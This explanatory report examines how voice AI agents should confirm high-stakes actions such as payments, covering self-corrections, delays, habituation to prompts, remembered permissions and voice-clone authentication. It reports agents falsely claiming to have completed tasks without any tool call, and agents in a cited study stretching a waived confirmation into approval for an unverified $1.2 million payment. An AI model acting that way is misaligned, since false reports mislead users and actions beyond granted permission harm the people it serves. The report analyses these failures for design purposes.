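A specific phrase is the best of these when the user has no screen or keypad. It would probably have stopped the Portland message, since background talk rarely contains "send the message to" and the right name. But recognition errors tend to repeat. An agent that heard "fifteen" as "fifty" once may well do so again, and the repeated error would look like confirmation. Having the user say the number digit by digit avoids most of this.

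A tap seems best for confirming a payment when the user is holding a phone, because the user can see the number and the last step doesn't depend on speech recognition. None of the four answers proves that the person giving it is authorised to spend the money.

An agent can also treat the answer as uncertain evidence, as the flight-booking system did with "Boston" and "Aspen". Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) found in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* that a model built to do this significantly outperformed the rules of thumb most systems used. A faint "yeah" over a noisy line would then raise the agent's confidence, but perhaps not enough to justify a transfer.

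### Waiting for the end of the sentence

People often correct themselves as they speak, as in "Send Ann fifty, sorry, fifteen." An agent that acts before the sentence ends can send the wrong amount.

Latif and colleagues used a simulation to test the value of waiting. Each request lasted two seconds and reached the agent in 0.4-second pieces. Users corrected themselves in 15% of requests and hesitated without changing anything in another 10%.

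| When the agent acts | High-risk requests with a correction in which it acted on the old words | Average time from start of request | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it can | 38.6% | 0.92 s | 0.27 |
| Always at the end of the request | 2.4% | 2.00 s | 0.34 |
| At the end for high-risk actions, at once for others | 2.4% | 1.36 s | 0.39 |

Waiting only before high-risk actions prevented as many of these errors as always waiting, and added 0.44 seconds on average instead of 1.08. Low-risk requests didn't wait at all, while high-risk ones took about a second longer, which seems acceptable for a payment. Only 15% of requests contained a correction, so the share of all high-risk requests that went wrong in this way fell from about one in 17 to one in 280.

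The reasoning behind the rule is that an agent should keep listening while the expected benefit of hearing more outweighs the delay. In the simulation, a correct action scores 1 point, a wrong high-risk action loses 10, and each 0.4 seconds of waiting loses 0.05. Suppose the agent cannot ask a question and there is a 1% chance that the user is about to correct the request. Waiting before a high-risk action gains 1% of the 11-point difference between a correct and a wrong action, or 0.11, which is more than the 0.05 lost to the delay, so the agent should wait. For a low-risk action, where a mistake loses 1 point, waiting gains only 0.02, so the agent should go ahead.

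Nobody has yet tested this on recorded speech, so Latif and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. A test would need recordings of people correcting themselves naturally. The rule also depends on knowing when the request is complete. With the fuzzy rules, the simulated agent acted on the old words 6.1% of the time when it had to judge completeness from a noisy score.

Real agents may be worse at judging when a caller has finished speaking. On τ-Voice's realistic calls, OpenAI's model started talking before the caller had finished 14 times per 100 turns, Google's 21 times and xAI's 84 times. An agent that does this while confirming an amount may read out "fifty" while the user is saying "sorry, fifteen", and then have to work out which number the next "yes" refers to.

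#### Holding the tool call

Developers can now enforce some of this waiting in software. *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed* describes a setting that Deepgram, which sells speech software for voice agents, introduced in 2026. To reply quickly, a Deepgram agent starts preparing its answer before the recogniser has confirmed that the user has finished. The system already held back the spoken reply until then, but it sent tool calls immediately, so an agent could book an appointment while the user was still changing the time.

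With the new setting, the system holds calls to selected tools until it has confirmed the end of the user's turn. If the user keeps talking, it discards those calls. Other tools still run immediately, so holding a payment doesn't delay a lookup. Developers have to turn the setting on for each tool, because Deepgram left it off by default to avoid changing existing agents. It would be easy to forget one, so developers should go through the whole list of tools and decide which can do lasting harm.

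A turn can end before the user has finished thinking. The user may stop for two seconds, remember that Ann asked for fifteen, and start again. Deepgram's system then tells the developer's application to cancel any outstanding call it has received, but that won't reverse a payment the application has already made. Holding the call works best together with an explicit confirmation, which gives the user another moment to think.

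#### Corrections after the yes

A yes should apply only to the exact action that the user heard. Suppose the user agrees to a transfer on Friday and then says, "Actually, make it Thursday." OpenAI's advice for a similar change to an appointment translates into these steps:

1. Record Thursday as the current request and delete the confirmation for Friday.
2. Give the request a new version number, so that the application can recognise and ignore late results from the old one.
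3. Ask the user to confirm the new details.
4. Just before acting, check that the details and the confirmation still match.
5. If the Friday action has already gone through, deal with that before starting another.

Without the last step, a change of date could turn into two payments.

### Delays, undo and what the agent reports afterwards

For an irreversible action, the designer should use a delay rather than an undo button, although the two can look the same on a screen. During a delay before a payment, the agent hasn't sent the money, so cancelling only deletes a waiting command. An undo has to reverse something that has already happened, which may be impossible.

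The delay has to be long enough for the user to notice the mistake. Ten seconds will help someone who realises at once that they said yes too quickly, but not someone who spots the error later in a written notice. Ann's payment already has a delay, because the user asked for it to be made on Friday. The agent could immediately send a message showing the amount and payee, with a cancel button that works until Friday. If users notice 90% of misheard amounts during the spoken confirmation and half of the rest when they read the message, only 5% go unnoticed.

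A delay shouldn't replace the question, though. "I'll send it in thirty seconds unless you say stop" is an implicit confirmation, so the agent will go ahead even if the user has walked into another room and can't hear it.

As with the robot arm, stopping should be much easier than starting. During the delay, the agent can accept "wait", "no" or "hang on" from anyone. The developer has to make sure the command stops the action as well as the speech. OpenAI warns that interrupting the agent's speech in GPT-Live doesn't stop the work going on in the background. The application must cancel that work separately, and the agent shouldn't say it has cancelled the payment until the cancellation succeeds.

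#### "I've updated your shipping address"

In one τ-Voice call, an agent told the customer, "I've updated your shipping address," without having made any tool call. Fabrications like this were the first critical error in 12 of the 91 failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined. Six of the 12 were in tasks that were hard for voice agents even with clean audio, and six were in tasks that the agents failed only with realistic audio.

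A false report can do as much damage as a wrong action. If an agent says it has changed a delivery address when it has not, the customer has no reason to check, and the parcel goes to the old address. Confirming beforehand cannot prevent this, because the customer may have confirmed the right change.

Developer errors can contribute to false reports that an action is complete. OpenAI warns that if the instructions mention "lookup_order" but the tool is actually called "search_orders", the model may invent a call or falsely report that the job is done. *Prompting GPT-Live* adds that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" doesn't show that any work has begun.

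The remedy is to tie what the agent says to what the bank's system has reported. For Ann's payment, the wording could follow the actual state:

- Before the user agrees: "I haven't sent it yet."
- While the command is running: "I'm sending it now."
- After the bank confirms: "I've sent fifteen dollars to Ann Reed."
- After the bank refuses: "The payment didn't go through."
- If the connection drops before the bank replies: "I don't know yet whether the payment went through. I'll check before trying again."

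In the third case the agent should take the amount and name from the bank's reply, which gives the user one more chance to notice an error. The last case needs the most care because the bank may have made the payment even though its reply got lost, so an agent that tries again could pay Ann twice. OpenAI recommends that the agent describe the result as unconfirmed and not retry automatically.

### How the guides for builders compare

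The published guides mostly agree in principle. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, written for developers who use its speech software, recommends explicit confirmation when confidence is low, when the application can't undo the action, or when business rules require it, such as before a payment. It limits implicit confirmation to cases with high confidence and low stakes, because users may miss an error or be reluctant to correct it. This is better than relying on confidence alone. OpenAI's defaults for payments and irreversible actions are similar.

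The examples are less consistent. In Google Cloud's sample conversation, a user asks for a plane ticket to Guatemala on May 19th at 9 p.m., and the agent replies, "Ok, we have booked you a ticket". The agent repeats the destination, date and time only after buying the ticket, and it never mentions a price. If a developer copied this pattern, users would learn of a mistake only when it was too late to prevent it.

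AWS's *External tool integration* recommends designing tool calls to cope with recognition errors and giving "verbal confirmation" when the agent consults a tool. Here the phrase seems to mean telling the user that the tool is in use, since the user can't see it. An agent that said "I'm making that transfer now" would be following the advice without asking the user anything. The page covers the first version of Nova, and AWS directs users of Nova 2 to a newer guide.

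Developers can also require too many confirmations. OpenAI advises against the instruction "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" because its newer voice model follows instructions literally and would ask before harmless lookups. OpenAI suggests requiring confirmation only for actions that modify the user's data. Taken literally, that rule is a little too narrow, since unlocking a door changes no data but should still require confirmation.

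A developer then has to test whether the agent follows the rule. Checking the final result isn't enough because, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out, an agent can leave every record in the right state and still have skipped a required confirmation. EVA-Bench therefore also uses a language model to judge whether the agent kept to its instructions and the company's policy. For a payment, the developer can run a simpler and stricter test by comparing the times in the log and failing any call in which the agent sent the money before the user had heard the amount and agreed to it.

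## What do confirmations cost users, and when do they stop working?

Every confirmation takes a few seconds. If there are too many, some people will switch them off or stop using the agent, and others will start saying "yes" without listening. Psychologists call this loss of attention "habituation." It is the most dangerous of these problems because users also catch fewer errors when a confirmation matters, such as before a bank transfer.

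Users catch fewer errors when an agent asks for confirmation more often, because they become habituated to the prompts. The rule for choosing between acting and asking doesn't account for this, since it treats the catch rate as fixed.

### The time it takes to check

If a short spoken question and its answer take five seconds, someone who gives 20 commands a day and confirms them all would spend about ten hours a year on confirmations.

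Prompts on a screen aren't necessarily faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action.

A check can also save time if it catches a mistake before the agent builds on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied this trade-off in multi-step computer tasks, not in speech. They first watched eight people supervise agents that planned trips, filled shopping carts and edited images. When something went wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

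1. Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: go back through the agent's steps to find the first wrong one.
3. Correct: tell the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that point.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the task themselves.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses when to check so as to minimise the total expected time. Suppose each step is right with probability a, and the agent takes n steps before the next check. Let c be the time to confirm the result, g the time to inspect one step, f the time to explain a correction and r the time to redo one step. The expected time spent on checking and repair is

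c + Σ aᵐ⁻¹(1 − a)[mg + f + (n − m + 1)r],

where the sum runs over every possible position m of the first error, from 1 to n. A longer gap means fewer confirmations, but also more steps to inspect and redo if the agent makes a mistake. The full model works backwards from the end of the task to find the best set of checkpoints, and it can use a different accuracy for each step.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checkpoints, they finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

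The real saving is probably smaller, because every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. The participants also didn't try checking every step, so the result shows that some checks are better than one at the end, but it doesn't show how many would be too many.

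A voice agent should therefore confirm details that later steps depend on, such as the date of a trip before it looks for hotels. But the model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which isn't true of a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### When users switch the questions off

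The best evidence on annoyance comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

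*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval. Some users chose that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, since they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Something similar happens with alerts in hospitals. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. In some, staff turned alarms off because nurses had been unable to keep up with them before.

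Unnecessary confirmations can therefore lead users to turn off necessary ones. If an agent asks before turning on every lamp and has a single setting for all confirmations, a user who switches them off also loses the check on payments. Lamps and payments should at least have separate settings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, reports that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

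### How people stop noticing

People look at a repeated message for less and less time. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which the time spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. This is sensible if the message never changes, but in a confirmation the amount or the name changes while the rest of the sentence stays the same, and the user has to notice the change.

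Habituation can also spread to new messages. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, and fatigue didn't explain it. A 2025 paper with the same title reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the problem.

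A user who says "yes" to a dozen questions about lamps and music may say it just as automatically to a payment, which is a good reason not to use the same form of confirmation for everything. Having the user say the amount instead would break the habit.

None of these experiments measured whether people habituate to a voice assistant's questions. There is some reason to expect it, since *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* reports that the brain's response to repeated sounds weakens much as it does for images. *Can You Hear Me Now?* tested warning sounds for people choosing phone apps, but it discusses habituation only as a possible problem. Most of its participants installed apps once a week or less, so they would rarely hear the warnings, whereas a voice agent could ask for confirmation many times a day.

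#### Clinical alerts

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of all these alerts and 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions.

Many of the overrides may have been correct decisions rather than a result of habituation. An alert about a drug the patient has already taken safely is a false alarm, and the paper was about how to find such alerts. But if clinicians should ignore nearly every alert, they have little reason to read the next one carefully.

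More specific alerts can do much better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers that a patient's genes made riskier. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024, with no steady decline. These are yearly totals, not records of individual clinicians over time, but they suggest that people can keep responding to an alert for years if it is rare and usually relevant.

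Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to deal with at once, or they may have grown used to seeing the same alert. The difference matters to a designer because an overloaded user needs the question at a better moment, while a habituated user needs fewer questions overall.

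#### Approval prompts in AI agents

Anthropic ran the most direct test of whether people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

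Habituation would produce this fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even the early figure of 17% is very low, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of prompts that showed a command without making its effect on the user's files clear. A spoken confirmation like "Fifty dollars to Ann Reed" is much easier to judge than a command, and RoomLine's callers objected to 90% of wrong values when it asked them outright. The decline during the session is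 therefore more relevant to voice agents than the low starting point.

People seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

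Longer-term data on code review show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents may have improved during that time, in which case approving more was reasonable. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

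Yan's experiment is evidence that more prompts don't always make users less careful. Its simulated agent tried seven things that the user's task didn't require, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the agent got permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
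| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to produce habituation, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the result should make designers cautious about assuming that fewer prompts will get better answers.

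### How confirming everything can backfire

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a household gives its agent 1,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful to get wrong, such as payments and messages. The agent gets 10% of these wrong, and 10% of the rest. Users catch 90% of errors when the agent confirms 10% of commands, but the catch rate falls by five percentage points for every further 10% of commands it confirms. Each confirmation takes five seconds.

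| What the agent confirms | Catch rate | Costly errors left | Trivial errors left | Time spent confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| The 100 costly commands | 90% | 1 | 90 | 8 minutes |
| Those and 400 others | 70% | 3 | 62 | 42 minutes |
| Everything | 45% | 5.5 | 49.5 | 83 minutes |

An agent that confirms everything prevents about 40 additional trivial errors, such as playing the wrong song, but lets through four or five additional serious ones. The user also spends an extra 75 minutes answering questions.

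Nobody knows how quickly the catch rate falls for a real voice agent, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate. The agent confirms all 100 high-stakes commands under either policy, so confirming the other 900 can't catch any more errors in those 100. Confirming everything lets more of those errors through if the catch rate falls even slightly, and the same number if it doesn't fall at all, as Yan's results might suggest.

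This assumes that the designer knows which commands would be harmful if carried out by mistake. In the example, confirming everything becomes the safer policy only if the designer overlooks more than about half of them. The agent should judge the potential harm from the tool call, because a harmless request can turn into a payment if the agent mishears it.

### "Just do it": how long should a permission last?

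A user who is tired of questions may tell the agent to stop asking. The agent has to decide whether that request covers only this action, similar actions or all actions.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that AI agents often extend such a permission much too far. They tested six models in text, not speech:

1. The agent received one of 20 trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother.
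2. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note about the user for future sessions.
3. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent received a high-stakes task. Looking into the details would reveal a reason to ask the user before going ahead.

In the last step, the agent's instructions still included a warning to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often five of the models acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios involving matters such as finance, housing and welfare.

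| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

In one case, a user had waived confirmation for deleting some test results, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A later task was to apply payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but applied the settings in all ten runs with it.

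The scenarios were designed to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. The newest model in the table did far better than the oldest, but it still skipped a needed check 5% of the time, which is too often for an agent that handles money.

Part of the problem was that 93% of the 599 notes the agents wrote recorded a broader permission than the user had given. But better notes wouldn't be enough, because even the narrower ones led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. The transcripts, which kept the user's exact words and the original context, also made the agents less careful.

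An automatic reviewer can make the same mistake. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in a test, Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as authorising the action.

#### Keeping a permission narrow

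A remembered permission should include the action, the recipient, a limit and an end date. "Send Ann Reed up to $20 a week for lunch until the end of March" is narrow enough to be safe for many people, but "Don't ask me about payments" is not. If the user says "just do it" about a lamp, the agent should turn on that lamp without storing any permission for payments.

The application should also enforce the limit itself. Claude Code's automatic mode does this in part. It keeps a user's narrow rules, such as permission to run code formatters, but ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

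Liang and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask before it relies on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. This is right for most payments, but a little too strict for small, regular ones. If the user caps these at $20 a week, they know the most that a mistake can cost before the next statement arrives. The agent should read the permission back when the user grants it, as with a price limit for automatic buying. Users rarely grant such permissions, so they are more likely to listen.

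Standing permissions probably won't remove most confirmation questions. When Yan let participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

### When an extra question defeats the purpose

Many people use voice because it is convenient. The case against extra questions is much stronger when the alternatives to voice are difficult or unsafe for the user.

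A tap on a screen that shows the payee and amount is a good confirmation for someone who can see and reach the screen. A blind user would need a screen reader to speak the details, which adds another spoken turn. Someone who can't use their hands may be unable to tap. A driver shouldn't be reading a payment screen, and even a spoken question can come at a bad moment, such as at a busy junction.

Each extra turn also gives the agent another chance to mishear. Suppose an agent understands 80% of what a person with slurred speech says. A command followed by one confirmation works the first time in 64% of cases. A second confirmation lowers that to 51%, so about half of this user's commands could fail on the first try.

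The opposing argument is that some of these users also have the most to lose if the agent doesn't ask. A blind user or a driver can't glance at the screen and notice that $15 has become $50, so the confirmation may be their only chance to catch the error before the money is sent.

It is better to keep the check and make it easier to complete. The agent can put all the important values into one question and skip questions about lamps and music. It can accept an answer from a switch, a headset button or a short word that the recogniser reliably detects in that user's speech. Capped permissions for regular payees are especially useful because they replace many small confirmations with one careful conversation. When the user is driving, the agent can change the route immediately but hold a payment until the car has stopped, unless the driver says the payment can't wait.

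## When is a spoken yes not enough?

Some mistakes would do so much harm that an agent shouldn't act even after the user has said yes. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent. A correct payment saves the user a minute with the banking app, while a wrong one causes about 17 hours of trouble, so in minutes, G = 1 and C = 1000. The agent is 95% sure it has the request right, and asking a question takes 0.3 minutes of the user's time. The user catches 90% of errors, as RoomLine's callers did when the system asked them outright.

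Acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 1000, or about −49. Asking first adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 1001, or about 45, but the asking itself subtracts 0.3, so the total is about −4.3. Declining a genuine request is worth −0.5, so on these numbers the agent should decline.

A user's yes can make a payment more likely to be correct without making it likely enough to justify acting. If users approve every correct payment and one in ten incorrect ones, a yes raises the probability that the payment is correct from 95% to about 99.5%. But with so much at stake, making the payment is better than declining only when that probability is above about 99.85%.

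Adding an independent check that also catches 90% of errors raises the share caught to 99%, because the question and the check together miss only 10% of 10%. If using both subtracts a total of 0.6 from the value of going ahead, the net value is about −0.1, which is now better than declining.

| What the agent does | Errors caught | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0% | −49 |
| Asks once | 90% | −4.3 |
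| Asks the same question twice, and the repeat catches nothing new | 90% | −4.6 |
| Asks, then uses a check that catches half of the remaining errors | 95% | −2.1 |
| Asks, then uses an independent check that catches 90% of them | 99% | −0.1 |
| Declines | – | −0.5 |

The agent could also be more certain before it asks. If it chose the landlord from a list of saved payees and was already 99.5% sure, a single question would be enough, because asking would be worth about 0.2.

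### Why asking again doesn't help

The 99% figure holds only if the extra check catches errors that got past the first question as reliably as it catches others. Repeating the question doesn't meet that condition, because whatever let an error through the first time is usually still there. For example, a user who has misremembered an account number will approve it again, and the girl who got the dollhouse would presumably have said yes again too.

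Verifying the speaker's identity could catch most commands from unauthorized people, even if it did nothing about misheard words.

A designer who adds a second check to a spoken yes should ask what would make both fail together. A spoken yes and a spoken code both fail if the user isn't listening to the payment amount. A payment screen on a locked phone is less likely to fail along with the spoken yes, because the screen doesn't depend on the microphone and a guest can't unlock the phone.

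| Check | What it proves | Can it reveal a wrong amount? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken code | The speaker knows the code | No | Other people overhear it |
| Voice matching | The voice resembles an approved user's | No | Software can copy the voice |
| Approval on a locked phone | Someone could unlock the phone and chose to approve | Yes, if the screen shows it | People tap without reading |
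| Call-back to a number on file | Someone answered that phone | Yes, if the caller states it | A thief may have taken over the number |
| Second person | Somebody else agreed | Yes, if they know the right amount | They may rely on what the first person told them |

### Spoken codes

Door locks are the most common use of spoken codes. Google certifies a smart-home product only if its maker requires a PIN for any command that unlocks a door, opens a garage, gate or window, disarms an alarm, or switches a security camera on or off. For locking a door or arming an alarm, Google suggests asking for a yes or no. This distinction is sensible because a stranger does much less harm by locking a door than by unlocking it.

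Amazon's Alexa works in a similar way. When Amazon introduced voice unlocking, Consumer Reports wrote that the feature was off by default. To turn it on, the owner had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password and choose a PIN to say each time. The lock maker Eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa* describes the same step, with a four-digit PIN. Alexa's four-digit code for purchases is optional.

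A correct code proves only that the speaker knows it, and anyone who hears the owner say it, including children, knows it too. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for signing in to government services, notes that passwords can be replayed because the same secret works each time. Schlage, another lock maker, advises owners to change a spoken PIN regularly. NIST forbids services from requiring regular changes to ordinary passwords, but people don't say those aloud at home, so Schlage's advice seems right for a spoken PIN.

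A code that works only once would be better. The user could read a fresh number from an app on their phone, and anyone who overheard it would gain nothing. A code of either kind also offers some protection against people who deliberately play commands to a device, such as a caller whose voice reaches a smart speaker through an answering machine, the example in Tedee's *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?*

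Requiring a code does not protect against misheard words. If the user says "fifteen" and the agent hears "fifty", giving the right code approves a payment of fifty. The agent still has to state the amount before asking for the code.

Some checks take no effort from the user. Google gives the example of a door that requires a code only when the owner's electronic key fob isn't nearby. The fob doesn't identify who spoke, so a guest standing next to the owner could still open the door, but that is a much smaller risk than someone outside shouting a command through the letterbox.

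### Voice matching

Voice matching is convenient because the spoken command also serves as evidence of who is speaking. But Alexa's option to accept orders only from recognised voices doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books and Prime videos, or payments through Amazon Pay, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Parents who turn this option on may be less protected than they think.

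Google uses voice matching to protect personal information. According to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, if a smart speaker doesn't recognise a voice, it treats the person as a guest and withholds personal results. An earlier version of Google's advice warned that someone with a similar voice might still be able to send an email or see the owner's calendar.

These settings are useful against ordinary household accidents, because a child doesn't usually sound like a parent and a visitor who says "buy it" as a joke isn't trying to imitate anyone. The settings are much weaker against someone who uses a recording of the owner and free software to imitate the owner's voice.

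In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a speaker-recognition model accepts cloned voices. They trained three open-source voice-cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the model's threshold to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000, but it accepted 43.1% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third.

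Hong and colleagues describe this as a failure of commercial products, but they tested only one model, which they had trained themselves. A bank's system could do better or worse. The result still shows that a low error rate against ordinary impostors is almost no guide to how a system handles cloned voices.

Software that detects artificial speech helps less than its reported accuracy suggests. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three systems it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. Both rates are measured at the setting where the detector wrongly rejects real speech as often as it wrongly accepts fake speech, so a voice agent that relied on it would turn away about a quarter of genuine users and accept about a quarter of fakes from the newer systems.

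NIST bans voice comparison as a way of proving identity, though it allows fingerprints and faces alongside a physical device. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks that once advertised "Your voice is your password" are also reconsidering voice authentication, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI has "fully defeated" voiceprints. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the last day of Amazon's service for recognising callers by voice, though Amazon may have had other reasons for retiring it.

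A voice agent shouldn't send money just because it finds a good voice match, but it can still use a poor match as a reason to stop. If the voice sounds nothing like the account holder's, the agent should ask for more proof.

### Approval by hand

Several companies let users prepare a bank transfer by voice but not approve it by voice. A user can start a payment with Siri, Apple's assistant, by saying "Send $1 to Eric". According to MacRumors' *How to Use Apple Cash on iPhone and iPad*, the user then unlocks the iPhone with their face or fingerprint, taps "Send" and double-clicks the side button. Apple also asks for a face, fingerprint or passcode when someone sends money in its Messages app.

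India requires more than a spoken yes for payments on UPI, its national system for instant bank transfers. A user can say "make Rs. 10 payment to Arvind", but must then type the PIN on the screen or, during a call, on the phone's keypad, according to a circular that TaxGuru reprints. NPCI, which runs UPI, also demonstrated transfers through an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, in which everything was done by voice except the PIN (NPCI, 2023).

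Apple's *Control your home with Siri* says users must unlock their device before Siri will unlock a door. This way, they don't have to say a code aloud that someone could overhear.

Requiring the user to unlock their phone and approve the action is the strongest of the common checks because it can catch both an unauthorised speaker and a misheard amount, but people may approve without reading.

NIST used to accept a method in which the user compared a code on one device with a code on another and tapped to approve. It no longer does, because people approved without comparing the codes. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until the owner approved one to make them stop. Under the current rules, the user has to transfer a code of at least six digits from one device to the other, and the code expires within ten minutes.

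A voice agent could do the same by speaking a six-digit code for the user to type into their phone, which would tie the approval to the request they just made. Typing a code is too much work for a takeaway, but reasonable for a large transfer to a new payee. NIST wrote the rule for signing in to accounts, and people are probably more alert to a payment they asked for ten seconds ago. For most payments, a plain tap on a screen that shows the amount in large type seems good enough.

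### Calling back and asking someone else

A bank that doubts a spoken payment order can hang up and call the customer on the number it has on file. This check is useful even if the original caller had a perfect copy of the customer's voice, because someone with access to that phone must also agree to the payment. The check doesn't work if the bank calls a number that the caller has just supplied.

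A thief can also steal a phone number by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card. NIST therefore treats calls and text messages as a restricted method of authentication, and tells services to check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before relying on either.

For very large payments, a company can require approval from a second person, but that person may simply trust the first. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from an AI-generated voice that sounded like the company's chief financial officer. Calling the officer back on a known number would have been a much better check than listening carefully.

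On current evidence, careful listening is not much use for detecting AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. A review, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person in about 80% of trials, and recognised AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time.

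Listeners accepted clones less often in *VIPBench* (2026), judging them to be a different person in 41% of responses. But they often misjudged real recordings of the same person in this way too, so the result doesn't show that they had detected the clones.

When a second person has to approve a payment, they should check it against something other than the spoken request, such as the invoice. An accountant who compares the amount with the invoice can catch a misheard number, a dishonest request or a mistake by the boss, which the agent's summary alone wouldn't reveal.

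### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

A yes covers only what the user knew when they said it. If a user says "cancel my flight and book me a window seat on the next one", and the next flight is full, their yes no longer justifies canceling the original flight.

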